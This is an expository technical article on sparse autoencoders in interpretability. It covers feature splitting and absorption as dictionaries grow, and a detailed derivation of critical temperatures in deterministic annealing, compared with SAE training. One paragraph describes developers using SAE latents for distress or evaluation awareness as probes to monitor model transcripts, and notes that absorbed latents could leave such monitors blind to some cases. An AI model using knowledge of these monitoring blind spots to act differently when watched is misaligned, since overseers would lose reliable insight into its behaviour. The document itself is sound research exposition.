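# Feature splitting as dictionaries grow: cluster phase transitions and whether any dictionary size is canonical

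## What happens to learned features when the dictionary grows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions that each ideally stand for one concept. The researcher chooses the length of the list in advance, and this choice affects which entries the SAE learns. In a small dictionary, one entry may cover all of mathematics. In a larger dictionary for the same model, separate entries for algebra and geometry may replace it. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also tend to have more entries that appear to cover a broad concept but don't activate on some clear cases of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks,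 disagree about why this happens and whether any dictionary size is the right one.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and in some layers each number is the output of one neuron. The passages that make a neuron fire often have nothing in common, so it is hard to interpret the vector by working out what each neuron responds to. Neurons that respond to unrelated kinds of text are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a single-layer language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

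The opposite failure also occurs, where a concept that the model clearly handles may have no neuron of its own. Bricken and colleagues checked the twenty passages that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one passage, for one neuron. Yet a direction in activation space tracked Arabic script well. At least 27 neurons contributed to it with a weight of 0.1 or more, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed it.

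The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than the network has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more features than that must let some directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input, because most overlaps then do no harm most of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that features at perfect right angles will also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy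 is to look for directions instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It has two halves. The encoder takes the vector $x$ and computes a number for each of $M$ latents, the learned units of the SAE:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{e}(x - b_{d}) + b_{e}\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires if its number comes out above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the latents that fired:

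$$\hat{x} = W_{d}\, f(x) + b_{d}$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of one latent, that is, the vector which the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fires. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the total activity of all the latents multiplied by $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty. A high $\lambda$ penalizes activity heavily, so training produces fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder direction to length one. Otherwise, training could lower the right-hand term without changing the reconstruction, by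 shrinking all the activity and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The dictionary size, $M$, is the number of latents in the SAE, and L0 is the average number that fire on one input. The loss penalises total activity instead of L0 because a count has no useful gradient for training. This penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem with a variant called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is essentially the reconstruction error alone. The researcher therefore sets L0 directly by choosing $k$, and no longer needs $\lambda$. A fixed limit on active latents replaces the penalty as the source of sparsity. The team, at OpenAI, used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million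 latents on the activations of GPT-4. About 7% of those latents were dead, meaning that they had stopped firing. In an earlier SAE from another group, only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Because latents can die, dictionary size is only an upper limit on the number of directions in use.

Dictionary size can grow much faster than L0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the dictionary grew 128-fold, from 768 latents to 98,304, while L0 rose only from 35.2 to 43.9 and reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. Dividing L0 by dictionary size shows that the average latent fires on about one in 22 inputs in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest. This drop would occur whether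 the old latents had split or had stayed the same while rare new ones joined them, so we have to examine the latents to know which happened.

### The first observation of splitting

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to describe feature splitting. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They compared three of these dictionaries, which had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents and the same sparsity penalty.

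Their main example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together fired on roughly the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters within base64 and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but one clue was that it responded especially strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. When the team decoded the passages on which each latent fired most, only the third latent's passages contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more base64 latents.

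The narrower latents differed in their effect on the model's predictions as well as in the text they fired on. The digit latent and the letter latent raised the probability of much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent did far less to raise the probability of digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization, which normally merges two adjacent digits into a single token, so a token that is a lone digit is almost never followed by another digit. The model had learned this trivial fact about base64, but the 512-latent dictionary had no separate latent for it.

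To compare latents across dictionary sizes, the team plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries on one two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Base64 latents from different dictionaries formed one tight cluster, and Arabic-script latents formed another. Latents with similar meanings had decoder directions at small angles to each other, whichever dictionary they came from.

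A second example, from technical writing, was less tidy. The smallest dictionary had a latent that fired on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had a version specific to machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". But when the team linked latents that fired on similar tokens, the links did not form a tree, because latents could both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next. This counts against any explanation in which groups only divide, since that would produce a tree. It is hard to judge how strongly from the drawing alone, because the links depend on a similarity cut-off that the team chose partly to keep the graph small enough to show.

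Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which an SAE would return if its dictionary size were unlimited. These features come in tight groups with similar directions, and a dictionary too small to hold them all returns one broader latent for each group. If so, a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one, and getting the size exactly right matters less than it might seem. They also considered that some features might form continuous families instead of separate items, in which case there may be no "correct number of features". Their evidence could not settle the question because it came from one very small model, and the most detailed parts of it came from a handful of latents they inspected by hand.

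### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Much of this literature uses "feature" for both a unit of the SAE and a property that the model represents. Using one word for both obscures the disputed question of whether they match. Below, "latent" refers to a unit of the SAE, and "feature" refers only to a property that the model represents.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent from a smaller dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the inputs that belong to the broad latent as approximately the union of those that belong to the narrow ones, which barely overlap. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Instead of one latent for tokens that begin with the letter L, they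 found one for lower-case "l" and one for upper-case "L". They do not consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and anyone who wants the broader concept can check whether either one fires.

Feature absorption, in which a broad latent fails to fire on cases that a narrower latent has taken over, does more damage. It arises when features form a hierarchy, where a child feature occurs only when its parent does. For example, "is the word *short*" is a child of "starts with S". In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S well. It fired on nearly all the examples they tried, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that token, and its decoder direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction.

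To check that this component mattered, the team switched off the "short" latent and measured how much this changed the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. The information about the first letter was therefore still there, but in a latent where nobody would think to look for it. Training tends towards this arrangement because it rewards using one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

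Unlike a split, absorption need not show up in a list of the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. All of those passages may fit the label perfectly, and the missing cases are missing from the list as well. (The word has a second use. *HiPACE* (2026) also writes of "parent absorption" for a dictionary that keeps only the parent and drops the children, which is nearly the reverse.)

Many researchers had hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call a canonical set of units, one that is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out no feature of the model) and atomic (no unit in it divides into smaller ones). A latent for blue squares, for example, is not atomic if the model represents "blue" and "square" separately. By this standard, the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues compared cannot both be canonical, because the first has one base64 latent and the second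 has three. Perhaps one of them is canonical, or some much larger dictionary is, or no dictionary is.

If the list of concepts depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, it is unclear which list is the model's. This matters in practice because developers already use these lists to examine their own systems. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes researchers searching transcripts of worrying behaviour for active latents, such as those that suggest distress or an awareness of being under evaluation. They can then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. A latent that fails to activate on some examples of its concept would miss those cases.

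There are four main accounts of what happens to learned features as a dictionary grows. One treats dictionary growth as a series of cluster splits, by analogy with deterministic annealing, a theory of clustering in which groups divide at thresholds that can be computed from the data. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) give this analogy some support by showing in *SplInterp* that SAEs generalise an autoencoder built on k-means, a standard clustering method. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, hold that the model has a fixed stock of atomic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent. Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting and absorption both follow from the SAE training objective, so neither is good evidence about how the model organises its concepts. Leask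 and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries and broke the latents of a large one into parts, and they conclude that no single size gives a canonical list of features and that researchers should pick the size that suits the task.

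## How deterministic annealing splits clusters at critical temperatures

The main control in deterministic annealing is a number called the temperature. As the user lowers it, clusters of similar data points split one after another, each at a temperature that depends on how widely its points spread. This is a theorem for squared-error clustering, and it does not by itself cover SAEs.

Rose developed deterministic annealing in a doctoral thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* (1991). Rose's later review, *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (1998), contains the full derivation.

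### Assigning points by probability

Let the data be $N$ points, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and let $K$ codevectors, $y_1$ to $y_K$, represent the clusters. Ordinary squared-error clustering looks for the codevector positions that minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest codevector. The standard algorithm, k-means, alternates between assigning every point to its nearest codevector and moving every codevector to the mean of its points. Neither step can raise the error, so the algorithm always converges, but often to a poor arrangement, because each point affects only the codevector nearest to it. Rose ran it 25 times from random starting positions on data from six Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. Only one run reached the lowest error, 6.4, and 80% of the runs ended at 12.5. Annealing reached a lower error than any of them, 5.7.

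Annealing begins by making membership uncertain. Each point $x_i$ belongs to every codevector $y_j$ with some probability $p(j|i)$, and the probabilities for one point add up to one. The average error becomes

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(j|i)\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2$$

Minimising $D$ alone would bring the hard assignments back, since moving probability to the nearest codevector always lowers the error. Rose therefore also rewards randomness, using the Shannon entropy as its measure:

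$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(j|i)\log p(j|i)$$

$H$ is zero when every point belongs to a single codevector for certain. It reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every point belongs equally to all of them. The quantity to minimise is

$$F = D - TH$$

This quantity has the form of what physicists call a free energy, which is an energy (here the error) minus temperature times entropy. The temperature $T$ sets how much extra error is worth accepting for one more unit of entropy. Rose justifies using entropy by arguing that, among all assignments with the same average error, the most random one adds the fewest assumptions.

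For fixed codevectors, we can find the best probabilities by setting the derivative of $F$ to zero, subject to each point's probabilities adding up to one. This requires $\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2 + T\log p(j|i)$ to have the same value for every $j$, which gives the Gibbs distribution:

$$p(j|i) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{-\lVert x_i-y_l\rVert^2/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature hardens the assignment of points to codevectors. Suppose a point lies at squared distance 1 from one codevector and 4 from another. The probability that it belongs to the nearer one is 52% at $T = 30$, 73% at $T = 3$, and above 99.99% at $T = 0.3$.

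For fixed probabilities, the same procedure gives the best positions:

$$y_j = \frac{\sum_i p(j|i)\,x_i}{\sum_i p(j|i)}$$

Under this centroid condition, each codevector is the mean of the data points, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to it. Alternating between the two formulas never raises $F$, and as $T$ approaches zero the procedure becomes k-means.

To anneal, the user starts at a high temperature, alternates between updating the memberships and the codevectors until the codevectors stop moving, then lowers the temperature a little and repeats from the same positions. The method is called deterministic to distinguish it from simulated annealing, which makes random moves and needs very slow cooling. At very high temperatures every point belongs equally to every codevector, so the centroid condition puts all the codevectors at the mean of the data, where they act as a single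 codevector however many there are.

### Deriving the critical temperature

The codevectors stay together until their shared position stops being a minimum of the free energy. To find that temperature, we first substitute the Gibbs probabilities into $F$, which leaves a function of the positions alone:

$$F^*(y) = -\frac{T}{N}\sum_i \log \sum_j e^{-\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2/T}$$

Now suppose that several codevectors coincide at the centre of a cluster. Move each codevector $y_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon\psi_j$, where $\psi_j$ gives the direction and relative size of its move. The centroid condition makes the first derivative of $F^*$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ zero, so stability depends on the second derivative. Half of it is

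$$\sum_j p_j\,\psi_j^{\top}\Big(I - \frac{2}{T}C_j\Big)\psi_j \;+\; \frac{2}{TN}\sum_i\Big(\sum_j p(j|i)\,\psi_j^{\top}(x_i-y_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the data that belongs to codevector $j$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $C_j$ is the cluster's covariance, with each point weighted by its probability of belonging to the cluster. It measures how far the points spread in each direction.

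The bracket in the first sum combines two opposing effects on the objective. The identity matrix represents the increase from moving a codevector away from its centroid while the assignments stay fixed. The $C_j$ term represents the decrease once the assignments adjust. If one codevector moves left and its twin moves right, some of the assignment probability for points on the left shifts to the left codevector, which is closer to them. This decrease grows with the spread of the points and shrinks as temperature rises, because the assignments hardly change at high temperature.

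The second sum consists of squares, so it can only make the arrangement more stable. To find when stability fails, we need a move that makes this sum zero. Rose keeps the other codevectors fixed and moves the coincident ones so that their displacements add up to zero, for example one to the left and one equally far to the right. Coincident codevectors have identical probabilities for every point, so their contributions cancel.

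Only the bracket remains. Along a direction of length one, $v$, it equals $1 - 2v^{\top}C_jv/T$, and $v^{\top}C_jv$ is simply the variance of the cluster along $v$. As $T$ falls, this expression reaches zero first in the direction where the variance is greatest. Writing $\Lambda_{\max}$ for that largest variance, the critical temperature is

$$T_c = 2\Lambda_{\max}$$

Below this temperature the codevectors lower the free energy by moving apart along the cluster's longest axis. This is the theorem in Rose's review.

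Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026) work out the first split in full in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*. Moving all $K$ codevectors together is stable at every temperature. Along an axis with variance $\Lambda$, there are $K-1$ independent ways of moving them apart, and the stability of each is proportional to $1 - 2\Lambda/T$. All of them lose stability when the temperature falls to $T = 2\Lambda$, so $K$ does not appear in the formula even though extra codevectors add more ways to split.

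The number of points in a cluster does not appear in the formula either. If two clusters are both far from everything else and have the same largest variance, they split at the same temperature, even if one has a thousand times as many points.

### Four points on a line

Four equally likely points at −11, −9, 9 and 11 have mean 0 and variance $(121 + 81 + 81 + 121)/4 = 101$, so the first split comes at $T = 202$.

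The two groups of codevectors separate gradually, starting close to 0 just below $T = 202$. Solving the centroid condition numerically puts them at about ±7.8 when $T = 150$, ±9.6 when $T = 100$ and ±9.99 when $T = 50$, where each group is almost exactly at the centre of a pair. A pair such as 9 and 11 has variance 1, so the next split comes at about $T = 2$. This value is approximate because the assignments are still very slightly soft at that temperature, but the correction is negligible.

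The number of distinct codevector positions therefore stays at two as the temperature falls from 202 to 2, a factor of 101. Such a range is called a plateau. At a temperature of 2, both pairs split at once, so the number goes directly from two to four. Once each point has its own codevector, the variance within every cluster is zero and no cluster can split further.

Now fix the number of codevectors and simply minimise the squared error, as k-means tries to do:

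| Codevectors | Best grouping | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four points together | 101 |
| 2 | −11 with −9, and 9 with 11 | 1 |
| 3 | one pair together, the other pair split | 0.5 |
| 4 | every point alone | 0 |

With three codevectors, one pair is split and the other stays whole. Either choice gives an error of 0.5, so two runs can return different clusters with equally good scores. A researcher can't detect this from the error, because it falls with every codevector added. Annealing with enough codevectors has no three-cluster phase. This difference matters for dictionaries because a researcher training an SAE chooses the number of latents, which is more like choosing the number of codevectors than setting a temperature.

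Srivastava, Baranwal and Salapaka (2018), in *On the Persistence of Clustering Solutions and True Number of Clusters*, define the length of a plateau as the logarithm of the ratio between the temperatures at its two ends. In the four-point example, the plateau at two clusters has length $\log 101$, or about 4.6. The plateau at three clusters has length zero because, after one pair splits, the other pair still has variance 1, so the critical temperature is still 2.

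Srivastava and colleagues give an example with nine Gaussian clusters in three groups. The plateau at three clusters is longer than the plateau at nine when the groups are far apart, but shorter when they are closer together. Plateau length therefore depends on the distances between clusters as well as their number. Srivastava and colleagues take the longest plateau as their estimate of the true number of clusters, but the shorter plateau is still present and also describes a real level of structure.

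### Effective clusters and the supply of codevectors

A user may supply a thousand codevectors and find that they occupy only two distinct positions. Rose calls the number of distinct positions the number of effective clusters, and it depends on the temperature and the data. *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (2022) extends this to infinitely many codevectors, which still occupy a finite set of distinct positions at a given temperature. According to *Annealing Optimization for Progressive Learning with Stochastic Approximation* (2022), the number of distinct positions also remains bounded between consecutive critical temperatures.

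This independence needs one correction to the method described so far. Suppose that ten codevectors coincide and then split into a group of seven and a group of three. In the Gibbs formula each codevector counts once, so the group of seven attracts points more strongly than the group of three, purely because of how the split happened to fall. Rose removes the effect by giving each effective cluster a single weight, $p_j$, in place of a number of copies:

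$$p(j|i) = \frac{p_j\,e^{-\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_l p_l\,e^{-\lVert x_i-y_l\rVert^2/T}}$$

Minimising the free energy over the weights as well makes each $p_j$ equal to the share of the data in cluster $j$. Rose calls this the mass-constrained version. Provided the user supplies enough codevectors, the result no longer depends on their number or on how they are distributed among the clusters.

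The program then needs to store only the effective codevectors. In *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering*, Mavridis and Baras (2021) replace each one with a pair a tiny distance apart whenever they lower the temperature. Above the critical temperature, the two drift back together and the program deletes one, while below it they separate and the program keeps both. This detects splits without calculating variances, but the user must choose a tolerance for deciding when two codevectors count as one, and a larger tolerance produces fewer clusters.

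If the codevectors run out, cooling stops adding clusters. With three codevectors in the four-point example, both pairs reach their critical temperature at $T = 2$, but only one has a spare codevector and can split. Further cooling hardens the assignments, and the procedure ends at the arbitrary three-cluster solution in the table.

### Temperature as the slope of the rate-distortion curve

The same calculation arises in data compression. The sender can name only the codevector a point belongs to, and the receiver then uses that codevector in place of the point. More informative descriptions allow smaller errors. The rate-distortion curve, $R(D)$, gives the least information per point needed for an average error of $D$. Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing the codevector reduces uncertainty about the point.

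One way to trace the curve is to minimise $D + T R$ for different values of $T$. Rose shows that this is the same problem as minimising the mass-constrained free energy. At the minimum, a small step along the curve leaves the sum unchanged, so $dD + T\,dR = 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{dR}{dD} = -\frac{1}{T}$$

Temperature thus sets the rate at which the solution trades off error against information. At a high temperature, the solution lies where the curve is shallow, so a little information removes a lot of error. Cooling moves it towards smaller errors, where the curve is steep and each further reduction requires more information.

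In the four-point example, the curve begins at an error of 101 and zero information, with a slope of −1/202. By $T = 50$, the error has fallen to about 1.17, and the codevector conveys almost exactly one bit, which identifies the pair the point belongs to. Cooling to just above $T = 2$ makes the slope 25 times steeper but lowers the error only from 1.17 to 1. A long plateau therefore corresponds to a near-corner in the curve, where a wide range of slopes leads to almost the same clustering. This gives a reason, independent of annealing, to prefer two clusters to three, because two clusters stay close to the best available tradeoff between error and information over a hundredfold range of slopes.

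When the number of codevectors is limited, annealing follows the rate-distortion curve only until staying on it would require more codevectors than are available. According to Rose, it then leaves the curve but stays as close to it as possible.

### Limits of the formula

Rose's thesis gives exact critical values for the first split and approximate ones for later splits. Before the first split, every point belongs equally to every codevector, so $\Lambda_{\max}$ can be computed directly from the data. The condition $T = 2\Lambda_{\max}$ still applies to later splits, but $\Lambda_{\max}$ then changes with temperature, because each cluster's covariance depends on the soft assignments. Treating the assignments as hard gives a good estimate of the critical value when the clusters are far apart, as in the four-point example, and a worse one when they overlap.

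The condition is also local, meaning that it covers only whether small movements away from a shared position lower the free energy. A very different arrangement may lower it further. To guarantee that the mean is the only solution, Felix Arredondo and colleagues need a much higher temperature, above twice the squared distance between the two most distant points. For the four points, that bound is 968, compared with a critical temperature of 202.

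This gap affects real data. Rose's review describes annealed solutions as totally independent of the starting configuration. Felix Arredondo and colleagues tested this on sixteen datasets, starting each run 20% above the first critical temperature. On fifteen of them, the codevectors gathered at the mean from every starting position tested, and annealing then reached the lowest error any of their methods found. On fresh draws of two of these datasets, annealing sometimes ended with slightly higher error than k-means.

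A dataset of handwritten digits was the exception among the sixteen. Most starting positions led somewhere other than the mean, even though the mean was locally stable. The 200 k-means runs on the digits produced 200 different solutions, and annealing reduced this number only to 49. The starting point therefore still mattered for the digits, which had the least obvious grouping of the datasets.

Rose describes a second kind of transition, mass growing, in which a new cluster appears with zero weight and gradually gains points instead of splitting from an existing cluster. This can begin well above the critical temperature that the formula gives for a split. For example, if 99 points are at 0 and one is at 10, the variance is 0.99 and the formula gives a critical temperature of 1.98. In the mass-constrained version, however, placing a second codevector with a very small weight on the distant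 point already lowers the free energy at $T = 21$.

We can check this by averaging $e^{(a-b)/T}$ over the data, where $a$ is a point's squared distance to the existing codevector and $b$ is its squared distance to the new one. Adding the new codevector helps if this average exceeds one. At $T = 21$ the exponential is about 106 for the distant point, which makes up a hundredth of the data, and the average comes to 1.07. A rare and distant group can therefore form its own cluster at ten times the temperature at which its parent would become unstable.

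A program that tests only for small separations misses this transition. Rose reports that an ordinary split often follows soon afterwards and corrects the omission, but that only preliminary results existed on directly detecting the growth of mass. The critical-temperature theorem therefore correctly describes when one position becomes unstable but does not fully explain where clusters come from.

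### Telling real splits from splits inside a cluster

Given enough codevectors, cooling eventually splits even clusters that have no substructure. In one of Rose's examples, the data came from six Gaussian clusters of equal variance. Annealing found two clusters, then three, and so on up to six. It still had six at about $T = 29$, but nineteen by $T = 17$. For a perfectly Gaussian source, the theory gives a continuum of codevectors instead of separate clusters. Finite samples add accidental clumps, and *How many clusters?* derives a limit on the number of clusters that a dataset of a given size can resolve.

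In *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*, Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020) looked for a way to tell when splits stop following real structure. They used Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as a sum of bell-shaped components, and gave every component the same variance, $\sigma^2$. Lowering $\sigma^2$ corresponds to cooling.

Felix Arredondo and colleagues place the first split at $\sigma^2 = \Lambda_{\max}$, while Rose places it at $T = 2\Lambda_{\max}$. They note that the two results agree and differ only in their temperature conventions. A Gaussian component weights a point by $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, and Rose's formula uses $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/T}$, so matching the exponents gives $T = 2\sigma^2$. In the four-point example, the splits come at $\sigma^2 = 101$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

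Bonnaire and colleagues placed 25 centres on simulated data with five round Gaussian clusters. For each centre they tracked $\Gamma$, the largest variance of the points that belonged to it, and plotted $\Gamma/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma^2$ fell. At first all 25 centres sat at the mean and their curves coincided. The ratio then rose, and when it reached 1 the centres became unstable and separated.

The ratio's next change distinguished the two kinds of split. If the centres had been covering two real groups, each centre moved to one of them, the variance it had to cover dropped sharply, and the ratio fell back below 1. If they had been covering a single cluster, they separated along its random irregularities, the variance did not drop as fast as $\sigma^2$, and the ratio rose past 1 and kept rising.

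The four points show one bounce. The ratio reaches 1 at $\sigma^2 = 101$. By $\sigma^2 = 50$, each codevector covers a variance of only 9.6, so the ratio has fallen to 0.19. It is below 0.05 by $\sigma^2 = 25$, then climbs slowly through the rest of the plateau and returns to 1 at $\sigma^2 = 1$, when the pairs split.

In the five-cluster experiment, one set of centres covered three of the clusters until $\sigma^2$ fell to about 9. The set then bounced and divided, with some centres going to one cluster and the rest to the other two. The centres on the single cluster later crossed the line. Those on the other two clusters split again before crossing it.

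Because Bonnaire and colleagues had generated the data, they could check these readings against the true labels. They scored the assignments on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect match. The score rose at each real split, reached 1 at the last one, and stayed there until the first split inside a cluster. When they discarded 70% or more of the points at random, they still found all five clusters, with variances close to the true ones.

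Another experiment used ten clusters in five dimensions, arranged in three larger groups. The 25 centres first split into three sets, one for each group, and at lower $\sigma^2$ each set split again among the smaller clusters. A single run thus recovered both levels of grouping, and both are real features of the data. The test of bouncing or crossing can rule out a split inside a single cluster, but it cannot determine whether three or ten is the correct number.

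The test worked well on round clusters with clear gaps between them. When clusters overlapped, or a small cluster sat inside a large one, a shared $\sigma^2$ caused the centre on the small cluster to pick up neighbouring points as well, which inflated the estimate of the cluster's size. Bonnaire and colleagues fixed this by letting each component's variance move around a common trend, which in effect gave each component its own temperature.

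Bonnaire and colleagues also ran 100 centres on data shaped like the branches of a tree, with points forming continuous strands of varying width. The centres first lined up along the longest axis of the data, as the theory predicts, and then spread gradually along the branches without sharp splits. They connect the absence of sharp transitions with the continuity of the data, but the run also included an extra term pulling neighbouring centres together, which may have smoothed the process.

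## The view that dictionary growth is a sequence of cluster splits

On this view, each latent stands for a cluster of activation vectors, and a larger dictionary divides those clusters more finely. Feature splitting is then the same process as codevector splitting, and deterministic annealing describes when it happens and in which direction. The view has a sound mathematical basis for dictionaries that allow one active latent per input. It becomes an analogy once several latents can be active together, and its central idea, that adding latents is like lowering the temperature, can lead to wrong predictions about the order of the splits.

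### Dictionaries with one active latent

Both k-means and an SAE rebuild data from a list of stored vectors. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) writes k-means as a matrix factorisation, $X \approx DA$, where the columns of $D$ are the codevectors. Each column of $A$ is the code for one data point, with a 1 in the row for that point's cluster and 0 everywhere else. Dictionary learning is the same problem, except that each code can have several non-zero entries of any size.

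Budd and colleagues build their comparison on this case. In their "k-means autoencoder", the encoder outputs a 1 for the region that contains the input and 0 for every other region, and the decoder returns the vector stored for that region. If $R_i$ is a region and $\nu_i$ its stored vector, the reconstruction loss without a sparsity penalty is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{x\in R_i}\lVert x-\nu_i\rVert^2$$

which is exactly the k-means objective. An SAE generalises this autoencoder in two ways. Its latents can take any positive value, and several can fire together. Each combination of active latents has its own region, so there can be far more regions than latents. A TopK SAE with 100 latents, five of them active, has up to 75 million.

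Budd and colleagues also prove that, with one active latent, these regions form a power diagram, in which each point $x$ belongs to the centre $\mu_i$ with the smallest value of $\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2-\alpha_i$. Each centre is a latent's row of encoder weights. The weight $\alpha_i$ depends partly on the latent's encoder offset, and increasing it while the other weights stay fixed enlarges the centre's region. They prove that with $k$ active latents, each region contains the points for which the same $k$ centres have the smallest values of this expression.

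Mass-constrained annealing also produces a power diagram if we assign each point $x$ to its most probable cluster, which is the cluster $j$ with the smallest value of $\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2 - T\log p_j$. So when one latent is active, the dictionary and mass-constrained annealing divide up the space by exactly the same rule.

The match is looser for reconstruction. A codevector is a fixed position, but a latent has a direction and a variable activation, so it can reconstruct any point along a ray. With the decoder offset at 0, two latents pointing in opposite directions can reconstruct the earlier four points at −11, −9, 9 and 11 exactly by activating at strength 9 or 11. Annealing has to split both pairs to represent the difference between 9 and 11, but the SAE gains nothing from splitting them.

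Because SAEs are more flexible than k-means, Budd and colleagues also compared them with the most accurate autoencoder that applies one linear map plus a constant in each region. This ideal autoencoder has its own $K_i$ directions in region $i$, and the loss charges $\lambda$ for each direction a point uses. They prove that the best solution starts from the region's mean and adds its leading principal components, the axes along which its points vary most. If the region has $N_i$ points and variances $\Lambda_{i1} \geq \Lambda_{i2} \geq \dots$ along those axes, it contributes

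$$N_i\Big(\sum_{\ell>K_i}\Lambda_{i\ell}+\lambda K_i\Big)$$

to the loss. An extra direction is therefore worth using if the variance along it exceeds $\lambda$. This threshold resembles a critical temperature, since it depends on the largest remaining variance and the number of points cancels out. But crossing it has a different effect: the region stays whole and gains a coordinate along its longest axis.

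SAEs are less accurate than this ideal because their regions share one set of decoder directions. In the ideal autoencoder, the first coordinate can mean one thing in one region and something unrelated in the next. In an SAE, each latent adds the same direction wherever it fires, which lets a researcher give it a single label. Budd and colleagues illustrated the difference in accuracy with 100 points from three clusters in a plane. A TopK SAE had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal component added to each cluster. Their theorems cover dictionaries of a fixed size, so they support the comparison with clustering but don't establish what happens to existing latents as the dictionary grows.

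Some researchers use SAEs as a clustering method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, trained on sentence activations to find different kinds of reasoning. The dictionary size sets the number of reasoning mechanisms to look for, and $k$ limits how many can be active in one sentence. The cluster view describes dictionaries like these almost literally, but it is less clear how much of it applies to a dictionary with millions of latents, dozens or hundreds of which are active at once.

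### Matching the terms of annealing and SAEs

| Annealing | SAE | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to a codevector | Reconstruction error | Exact |
| Codevector | Decoder direction | Exact for the k-means autoencoder, approximate with one active latent, an analogy with several |
| Number of codevectors supplied | Dictionary size | Exact, as both are upper limits |
| Effective clusters | Distinct live latents | Approximate: spare codevectors coincide, but spare latents may die or learn something else |
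| Membership probability | Activation | Analogy: one point's probabilities add up to one, but activations need not |
| Temperature | Sparsity penalty, or the inverse of dictionary size | Analogy |

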